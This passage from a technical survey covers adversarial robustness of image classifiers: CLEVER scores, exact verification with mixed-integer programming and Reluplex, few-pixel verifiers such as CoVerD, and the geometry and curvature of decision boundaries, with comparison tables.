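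3. Use the upper limit of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant, and divide the logit gap by it.

The untargeted score is the smallest result over all rival classes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) caps the score at R, the ball's radius, because the estimated constant might not apply outside the ball.

CLEVER needs no attack and runs on large ImageNet networks. But sampling can miss a small region with a steep slope. If the largest sampled norm is 5 and the fitted limit is 5.5, the score is 2/5.5 = 0.36. If the slope reaches 8 in a corner that no sample reached, the proved bound is 0.25, and an adversarial picture could exist at a distance of 0.3.

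Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance, just as it does with attacks. In an extreme case, a network first rounds every pixel to black or white. Its logits are constant almost everywhere and jump where a pixel crosses the threshold, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives its highest possible score, R. Yet changing a pixel from 0.49 to 0.50 may be enough to change the label.

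CLEVER's inventors replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by extending the score to networks that apply a non-differentiable transformation to the input, such as the rounding above. They also point out that the original score agrees well with the distances that strong attacks find. The extension deals with one kind of masking, but the score is still an estimate. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) list this kind of estimation among the methods with statistical guarantees. That classification is generous, because the guarantee depends on the samples being representative, and masking undermines that assumption. Goodfellow's objection still holds, since CLEVER can be a useful indicator but cannot supply the lower end of the interval.

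### Turning a network into constraints

Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit takes an input z and outputs max(z, 0), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z). As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is linear.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unit with linear constraints and one variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

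y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when a = 1. A general-purpose solver can then minimise the perturbation's size, subject to these constraints, the pixel limits and the condition that another class has the highest logit. The objective is linear for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and quadratic for ℓ2.

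A tiny network shows what the integer variables add. It has one input t and a logit gap of 1 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). The picture is at t = 0, so the true distance to the boundary is 1. Suppose we want to prove that no change up to size r alters the label.

- **Interval arithmetic** bounds each unit separately. Each can reach r, so the gap could fall to 1 − 2r. This proves robustness only for r below 0.5.
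- **The exact method** takes into account that the two units are never both positive. The gap cannot fall below 1 − r, so the proof works for every r below 1.
- **Linear relaxation** lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve. In this example it also gives 1 − r, but in deeper networks it usually gives a weaker bound than the exact method.

The solver solves the relaxed problem, fixes one of the binary variables at 0 and then at 1, and drops a branch once the relaxation proves that it contains no better solution. The problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the solver has to try every combination of their values. In practice, many units need no variable because their inputs cannot change sign within the permitted perturbations.

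Good bounds l and u are therefore crucial. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programs only for units it cannot settle. On one MNIST network, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image with separate bounds l and u, but more than an hour with a single symmetric bound.

### How far are attacks from a proved minimum?

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the distances found by the C&W attack with proved minima. They used Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLU units and can decide whether an adversarial image exists within a given distance. They started from the distance C&W found and ran a binary search until less than 0.001 separated the largest distance proved safe from the smallest at which an adversarial image was found.

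Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units. They trained one version normally and one with adversarial training. They attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 problems per network and norm. For ℓ1, they wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which adds 784 units to the problem, many more than the network has.

| Network, norm | Problems solved | C&W, average | Proved minimum, average | Average improvement over C&W |
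|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Hardened, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Hardened, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six problems are too few to say much about the ordinary network in ℓ1. In the other rows, C&W came close to the proved minimum on average, but in many cases that minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance. This happened because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution fixed this, but random initial steps hardly helped. When C&W did badly on one target, it often did badly on other targets for the same picture, so keeping the best result from the nine targets would not reliably remove the error.

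The solved problems may also be easier than the rest. On the ordinary network in ℓ∞, the average distance C&W found was 0.042 on the 38 solved problems but 0.063 on all 90.

The study also gives some evidence that attacks can be used to compare networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ problems that Reluplex solved for both versions, adversarial training increased the average proved minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Measured with C&W, the factor was 4.3. The attack's error was about the same on both networks, so it cancelled out in the comparison, whereas DeepFool's errors often do not. On 7 of the 35 problems, however, the adversarially trained network had the smaller minimum, by an average of 12.8%.

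#### What PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues solved minimum-distance problems on small MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They also compared the exact answers with certified lower bounds from faster, approximate methods. In ℓ∞, the best of these bounds was less than half the true minimum. So when the exact distance is unknown, much of the gap between the certified lower bound and the distance an attack finds can come from the bound rather than the attack.

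They then tested larger networks with fixed ℓ∞ budgets. For each test picture, the verifier had up to 20 minutes to find an adversarial example or prove that none existed. The next table compares the error rates from PGD with the proved ones. A range means the verifier ran out of time on some pictures. Unstable units could be either on or off within the budget.

| Network | Budget | Units | Unstable, average | Error under PGD | Proved error |
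|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% |

The errors include pictures that the network misclassified without any attack. For the small convolutional network trained for a budget of 0.4, those make up 26.13% of the test set. Another 22.85% had an adversarial example, but PGD failed to find one for 9.76% of the test set, or more than two in five of the vulnerable pictures. For the version trained for a budget of 0.1, PGD missed about one in nine.

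PGD mostly missed pictures whose nearest adversarial example was only just within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that, for these pictures, gradient descent reaches an adversarial example from only a small part of the permitted region. They ran PGD from a single random starting point per picture, so an attack with many restarts would probably miss fewer. We can't infer from the misses how much PGD would overestimate the distance, because an attack that fails at 0.4 might succeed at 0.41.

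Neither study measured how far DeepFool is from a proved minimum. The closest evidence is for C&W and PGD, which usually find smaller perturbations than DeepFool does.

### A two-sided bound near the boundary

An exact search may be unnecessary for images close to a smooth boundary. According to a proposition that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues take from earlier work, the gradient at such images points almost straight along the shortest path to the boundary. A limit on how quickly the gradient can change makes it possible to quantify how closely the two directions align.

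Let the gap be g, its gradient at the picture have length G, and L be a proved limit on how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. After a move of length d in any direction, the gap is at least g − Gd − ½Ld². After a move straight down the gradient, it is at most g − Gd + ½Ld². The distance at which each expression reaches zero gives a bound:

(√(G² + 2Lg) − G) / L ≤ true distance ≤ (G − √(G² − 2Lg)) / L.

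The upper bound requires 2Lg to be no larger than G². The next table uses G = 5 and L = 2.

| Logit gap | Linear estimate g/G | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.372 | 0.438 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0397 | 0.0403 |

When the gap is ten times smaller, the relative error falls from almost 10% to under 1%. DeepFool's first step is therefore provably close to the minimum for pictures near a smooth boundary. *On Extensions of CLEVER* also derives a guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers, though in practice it again estimates the quantities involved. ReLU networks have no finite L, so the formula does not strictly apply to most of the networks in these experiments.

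### Proving robustness to a few changed pixels

For changes to a few pixels, the verifier has to cover every choice of pixels as well as every colour. This is manageable for one pixel: for each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, the verifier lets that pixel take any value between 0 and 1 in each colour channel and tries to prove that the label stays the same. Each proof covers all 16.8 million colours, so 1,024 successful proofs rule out any one-pixel attack on the picture. Failed searches can't rule one out, however many are run.

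The number of possible pixel sets grows quickly with the size of the set. An MNIST image has 16 billion sets of four pixels, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 320 trillion sets of six.

#### Covering designs

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, checks large sets of pixels instead of checking every set of four separately. If no change to a particular set of 30 pixels alters the network's prediction, then no change to four pixels within that set does either. Calzone therefore looks for a covering design, which is a collection of larger sets (blocks) such that every set of four pixels lies inside at least one block.

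For example, seven pixels, A to G, form 21 pairs. Every pair appears in one of the seven blocks ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF, so 7 proofs replace 21. When a proof fails for a block, Calzone splits the block into smaller ones that cover the same choices. If the fast verifier still fails on a block that has only the permitted number of pixels, Calzone uses an exact mixed-integer solver to settle the case.

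Larger blocks mean fewer proofs but more failures, so the verifier first tests random blocks of each size and picks the sizes with the lowest expected running time.

Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change, partly because its coverings contained many more blocks than necessary. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the first covering with a more efficient one. Its verifier, CoVerD, starts from very small coverings provided by finite geometry. These are available for certain numbers of points, usually more than the number of pixels in the picture, so CoVerD deletes the surplus points from every block. The resulting blocks differ in size but still cover every choice of pixels.

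In one run on an MNIST image where any four pixels could change, CoVerD started with 292,561 blocks of about 34 pixels each, instead of 16 billion sets of four. About 94% of blocks of that size pass on the first attempt. Including all the splits, the run took 659,326 proofs and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards, and never needed the exact solver. On average, CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. It also proved some images robust to six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

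#### Counting pixels inside a block

Both verifiers let all the pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker is allowed to change only a few. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) computes the exact range of a linear function under a limit on the number of changed pixels. Suppose three pixels can lower a gap of 3 by at most 1.6, 1.2 and 0.4. If all three can change, the gap could fall to −0.2 and the proof fails. With a limit of two, the gap cannot fall below 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, so the proof succeeds.

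*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this with a verifier that splits the problem by how many of the changed pixels must lie in a particular set, while the others may be anywhere. The verifier estimates from samples which way of splitting will be fastest. Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per picture on most of them. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they first ran the σ-zero attack and left out any picture on which it fooled the network within the pixel limit.

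| Pixels that may change | Cases left after the attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 |

Each case is one picture on one network. For five-pixel perturbations, a version of CoVerD that counts pixels inside each block proved 375 cases, while the original CoVerD proved 100.

The attack gives an upper bound on the distance and the proof gives a lower one, so these counts also show how close σ-zero came to the true distance. Eleven of the networks, all for greyscale pictures, appear in every row of the table. On those networks, every case that σ-zero had not broken with three pixels was proved robust at that size, so it missed no perturbation of three pixels or fewer. In 91 cases its smallest perturbation had four pixels, which is therefore the exact distance. In another 109 cases it needed five pixels. Only ten proofs failed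 at four pixels, so five is the exact distance in at least 99 of those cases. On these small networks, σ-zero therefore nearly always found the exact distance when it needed five or fewer pixels, but for six pixels the bounds still differ in many cases.

#### Randomised ablation

Changing the classifier can reduce the computation needed for a certificate. In randomised ablation, the network classifies many copies of the picture, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and the most common label wins. If each copy shows 45 of 784 pixels and an attacker changes five, about 74% of the copies show none of the changed pixels and keep their labels. The attack can move at most 26% of the votes from the winning label to a rival, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 52 percentage points.

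The vote shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. Deng and colleagues note that such certificates are strong but make classification much slower. The certificates apply only to the voting classifier, so they do not bound the distance to the original network's boundary.

### How large can the network be?

Whether verification works depends on more than a network's size. In the tests by Tjeng and colleagues, the verifier took an average of 15 seconds per picture on the ResNet with 107,496 units and ran out of time on 0.31% of pictures. On the network with 500 units, it took over five minutes on average and ran out of time on 16%, because more than half of that network's units were unstable. But the ResNet had been trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

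In 2026, few-pixel verification was still limited to smaller networks. The largest network Deng and colleagues tested had 34,688 units and classified MNIST digits. On that network, with three changeable pixels, they proved eight of nine cases in an average of 13 minutes. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 units, they proved four of five. All these results are for images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. DeepFool and its successors are often tested on ImageNet networks, whose input images have about 50 times as many pixels.

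Simplifying a network can make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer of their 500-unit network to zero, along with a quarter of those in the second. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of pictures on which the verifier ran out of time fell from 16% to 3%. The proved bounds on the adversarial error narrowed from 14.4%–30.8% to 15.0%–18.3%.

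## What do the measured distances say about the shape of decision boundaries?

The adversarial distances in the previous sections are short, yet the same networks usually tolerate much larger random changes. A nearly flat decision boundary would produce both results.

### Why random noise rarely changes the label

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the image, and n is the unit vector pointing straight towards it. Moving the image a distance t along another unit vector v brings it closer to the boundary by t × (v·n), so it reaches the boundary when t = r/(v·n).

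Now let v be a random unit vector with d entries. We can rotate the coordinates so that n is one of the axes, which makes v·n a single entry of v. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and v·n is typically about 1/√d in size. A random perturbation therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest one.

The factor √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a typical ImageNet image. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.15 from the boundary, random noise needs a length of about 8 to reach it. Each entry then changes by about 0.15, which is the length of the whole adversarial perturbation.

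*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to partly random perturbations. The attacker receives m random directions and can combine them in any way. For a flat boundary, the shortest successful combination is about √(d/m) times the true distance r, where d is the number of input dimensions. If m is one hundredth of d, the combination is therefore about ten times as long as r.

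Curvature can make this estimate inaccurate. A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary for about √(d/m) × r. Over that distance, a boundary with a radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent plane by about (d/m) × r²/(2R). This bend is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/m) × r/2. The proof requires a radius of at least 5 × (d/m) × r, which is 500 times the adversarial distance for m = d/100 and over 15,000 times for a single random direction on CIFAR-10.

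Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 pictures per network. The table shows the measured ratio of distances divided by √(d/m), so a perfect prediction gives 1.

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

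Even at the worst figure, 1.10, the restricted attack needed 11 times the adversarial distance instead of the predicted 10. However, the table stops at m = d/100, and for a single random direction the paper shows only one example, an image of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" only once the noise is clearly visible. The search method was also similar to DeepFool, so an error in the adversarial distance would carry over into the ratios.

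### How curved is the boundary?

A later study measured curvature directly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, took the nearest boundary point they could find for each picture and calculated how the boundary bends there. In a direction u along the boundary, the curvature is

κ = uᵀHu / (‖u‖² × ‖∇g‖),

where g is the logit gap and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The radius of curvature is 1/|κ|. Dividing by the gradient's length is necessary because doubling all the logits doubles H without moving the boundary.

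The decision boundaries of a LeNet and a Network in Network were almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few when measured near a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curved directions bend more one way than the other, so the average curvature is negative when measured from a natural image and positive when measured from an adversarial image on the other side of the boundary. The paper uses this difference to detect adversarial images.

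Different pictures share many of these curved directions. The study combined the most curved directions from 100 training pictures into a 200-dimensional subspace and measured the fraction of various vectors' lengths that lay inside it.

| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two pictures | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

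The figure for random noise matches the value expected by chance, √(200/3,072) = 0.255. Adversarial perturbations have 36% to 41% of their squared length in 200 of the 3,072 dimensions (6.5%).

This is possible even though the shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and the curved directions run along it, because the subspace comes from other pictures. Where the boundary bends, its normal turns, so a direction that runs along the boundary near one picture can point across it near another.

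#### Curvature and DeepFool's quick convergence

Low curvature helps explain why DeepFool usually needs only a few steps. Each step moves to a plane that approximates the boundary, and a nearly flat boundary stays close to that plane over a wide area. At a sideways distance of 0.1, a boundary with a radius of curvature of 5 is 0.1²/(2 × 5) = 0.001 away from its tangent plane. DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which adds 0.003 to a perturbation of length 0.15, enough to cross the boundary.

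DeepFool can take many steps even when the boundary is flat, if the gap doesn't fall at a steady rate. For example, the gap (1 − x_1)³ has a flat boundary at x_1 = 1, but from x_1 = 0 each DeepFool step covers only a third of the remaining distance, and the attack takes ten steps.

DeepFool can converge quickly without finding the nearest point on the boundary. On a ResNet-18, its perturbations were at an average angle of about 82 degrees to the boundary's normal, whereas the shortest perturbation would be parallel to it. The boundary may be flat in most directions, but adversarial perturbations lie largely in the curved ones, where DeepFool's linear approximation is worst.

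#### What curvature means in a ReLU network

Measuring the curvature of a ReLU network's decision boundary takes some care because the boundary consists of flat pieces. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines curvature as the angle between neighbouring pieces and notes that the gradient's length alone doesn't determine how regular the boundary is. Second derivatives are zero inside each piece, so researchers have to estimate curvature from gradients at separate points or replace the ReLU units with smooth ones.

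*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that the decision boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The result is for networks with random weights, so it doesn't contradict the measurements on trained networks.

### Fifty short directions

The networks in the 2016 and 2017 studies are now outdated. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined a ResNet-50 and a larger WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, each with and without adversarial training. They used smooth units for the curvature measurements.

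They also criticise earlier curvature formulas because they came without derivations and did not all divide by the gradient's length. The 2017 paper has a related slip, as its printed formula for restricting H to the boundary is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Such an error would change only a few of the roughly 3,000 curvatures per picture, so the finding that most are near zero would still hold.

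For each of 100 test pictures, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest successful perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They found 50 such directions for every picture. The next table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows for how many of the 100 pictures the boundary was farther away than the stated ℓ2 length.

| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Hardened, 1st direction | Hardened, 10th direction |
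|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The tenth direction tests whether the boundaries are flat. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine flat boundaries around each picture, so a tenth direction perpendicular to the first nine would run parallel to all of these boundaries and never cross them. On the ordinary network, the tenth direction crossed the boundary within a distance of 0.25 for 89 of the 100 pictures. The boundary must therefore bend noticeably even over such short distances, at least in some directions.

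Random combinations of the 50 directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances. Adversarial pictures therefore fill large continuous regions, which contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that such pictures are isolated. For 50 of the pictures, the boundary was more curved within ten of these directions than within random directions, which agrees with the 2017 study.

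The two architectures gave similar results, but both are convolutional networks that classify 32 × 32 pictures. The study does not include vision transformers.

### Why can changing a few pixels be enough?

For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights on CIFAR-10, changing only the best single entry takes a perturbation about 15 times the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, while a typical random direction takes at least 55 times that distance. The single entry needs a smaller change because the attacker can choose the best of 3,072 entries. The best of 3,072 random directions would do about as well, so short one-entry perturbations can exist even if pixel directions aren't special.

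#### As many pixels as classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that changing about m entries should be enough to reach any chosen class in a network with m classes. They assume that the network is piecewise linear and that entries can take any value, however large. The argument has four steps:

1. Take the original picture x and any picture y of the target class, and draw a straight line between them.
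2. Record how the m logits change along this line. They trace a path made of straight segments.
3. Choose m entries of x. As long as the same ReLU units stay on, these entries affect the logits linearly, with m unknowns and m equations. There is almost always a change to the entries that moves the logits along the recorded path.
4. When a unit switches on or off, solve the new equations and continue. At the end, the altered x has exactly the same logits as y.

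Every step of the path changes the same m entries, so the ℓ0 size of the perturbation never exceeds m, however many steps there are. This argument would not work in ℓ2, where the steps could add up to a long perturbation. The path can get stuck when a unit switches, but changing one extra entry usually lets it continue.

For example, suppose changing two entries by a and b changes two logits by 3a + b and a + 2b. Lowering the first logit by 5 and raising the second by 5 requires a = −3 and b = 4, which is impossible for real pixels because they can change by at most 1.

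Shamir and colleagues tested the prediction on an MNIST network with one hidden layer. Their algorithm could turn a "7" into any other digit by changing 11 pixels but found no solution with 10, which agrees with the theory. However, the algorithm is designed to match all ten logits, while an ordinary attack only has to make one rival logit the highest. The prediction is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the number of entries an attack needs. For an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, the prediction is about 1,000 entries, yet σ-zero needed a median of only 5 to change the label of an ordinary ResNet-18.

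The theory also predicts that adversarial training cannot remove sparse adversarial examples, because the network stays piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. When pixel values must stay within the valid range, training can still make these examples harder to find, as training with PGD₀ did for a CIFAR-10 network. This does not contradict the theory, which puts no limits on pixel values, but for the same reason we can infer little from it about real images.

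#### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer a different explanation of small ℓ2 perturbations. They start from the observation that natural pictures lie on or near a surface, the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pictures. Autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, can often approximate this surface with a tenth to a hundredth as many dimensions as the full space.

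According to the model, training first moves the boundary close to the whole surface, then creates shallow dents, or dimples, that put each training picture on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary therefore leads off the surface, away from all natural pictures, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The perturbations are short because steep gradients off the surface let the network separate the classes with shallow dents.

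Shamir and colleagues showed both phases for points on a line and on a plane. They also restricted PGD attacks on real images to directions along the surface or off it. The perturbations off the surface were only slightly longer than unrestricted ones. Those along the surface were much longer and began to resemble the target class; one, for example, recolored an airplane to look like a bird.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. If the surface has one hundredth of the dimensions, a random vector has 99.5% of its length off the surface. By the √(d/m) formula, restricting an attack to any random subspace of that size would also make its perturbations about ten times as long. The results support the model only if restricting the attack to the surface makes the perturbations longer than that. The 2017 curvature study provides better support, because differences between natural pictures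 had even less of their length in the sensitive subspace than random noise did.

Measurements during training give mixed results. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes over the training data) and then levelled off, as the model predicts. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* tracked DeepFool distances on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. The boundary started very close to the pictures, moved sharply away during the first epoch, and then moved closer for the rest of training without levelling off. Changes in DeepFool's error could explain part of this later fall in distance. The distances were about the same for training and test pictures, but much shorter for misclassified ones.

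The 50 short directions are harder to reconcile with the model, which gives the boundary with each rival class its own direction off the surface. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes for any image, which suggests about nine short perpendicular directions, so the real boundary seems more crumpled than a few smooth sheets with shallow dents.

The model also doesn't predict how many pixels an attack needs to change. A single bright pixel probably moves a picture off the surface, so the model is compatible with one-pixel attacks, but it doesn't explain why they work on some pictures and fail on others.

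#### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019. They trained a second network only on adversarial pictures made against a first one, labelling each picture with the wrong class the first network gave it. The second network still classified ordinary pictures well, so they concluded that pictures contain faint "non-robust" features that people ignore but that help to predict the class.

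Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. In their account, the adversarial pictures lie just across the first network's boundary, so a network that learns their labels has to form a similar boundary. They consider the two explanations compatible, since the non-robust features could correspond to directions off the surface.

### Do one-pixel attacks make Goodfellow's explanation unnecessary?

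Goodfellow explained adversarial examples as the result of many tiny changes adding up. Su and colleagues argued that their one-pixel attack makes this explanation unnecessary. But the attack failed on most of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, so it can't explain why dense attacks succeed on nearly all of them.

The tests of the √(d/m) formula also support Goodfellow and colleagues. The formula assumes that the effects of all the entries add up as they do in a linear classifier, and its predictions were within 10% of the measured averages.

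Linearity isn't the whole explanation either, since a linear classifier with ten classes couldn't have a tenth short direction.

### What does adversarial training change?

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the pictures. In the table of 100 pictures, the median distance was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.5 and 1 for the one adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.5. Paiton and colleagues write in their abstract that the distances are smaller after adversarial training, but their results show that they are larger.

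Adversarial training also flattens the decision boundary, especially near the images. The training method affected both the boundary's distance from the images and its curvature more than the architecture did. After a line search, DeepFool's perturbations were still larger than SuperDeepFool's, but the gap was smaller on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks than on an ordinary one. Flatter boundaries would explain the smaller gap.

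In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. Moving off the image manifold then shortens the path to the decision boundary by less, so the smallest perturbation runs more along the manifold and looks more like the target class. Paiton and colleagues saw something similar in images of ships that the hardened network mistook for cars after perturbations added shapes that looked like wheels.

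#### Does robustness carry over to sparse changes?

Robustness can carry over between dense measures. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, training with ℓ∞ perturbations almost doubled the average ℓ2 distance that DeepFool measured on an MNIST network.

Robustness gained from training on ℓ∞ perturbations carries over much less to sparse changes. In the CornerSearch tests, this training gave little protection against changes to ten pixels, and a network that ranks first by one measure can do badly by another.

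For example, suppose a linear classifier has 100 input entries and a logit gap of 5, and training changes its weights from 1 for every entry to 5 for one entry and 0.2 for each of the others.

| Distance to the boundary | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| ℓ2 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Change needed in the best single entry | 5 | 1 |

The boundary is now four times as far away in ℓ∞ and almost twice as far in ℓ2. Before training, changing a single entry could not reach the boundary, because entries can change by at most 1, but now changing one entry from black to white is enough. The ℓ∞ distance depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so training can increase it by shrinking many small weights while one large weight remains or even grows.
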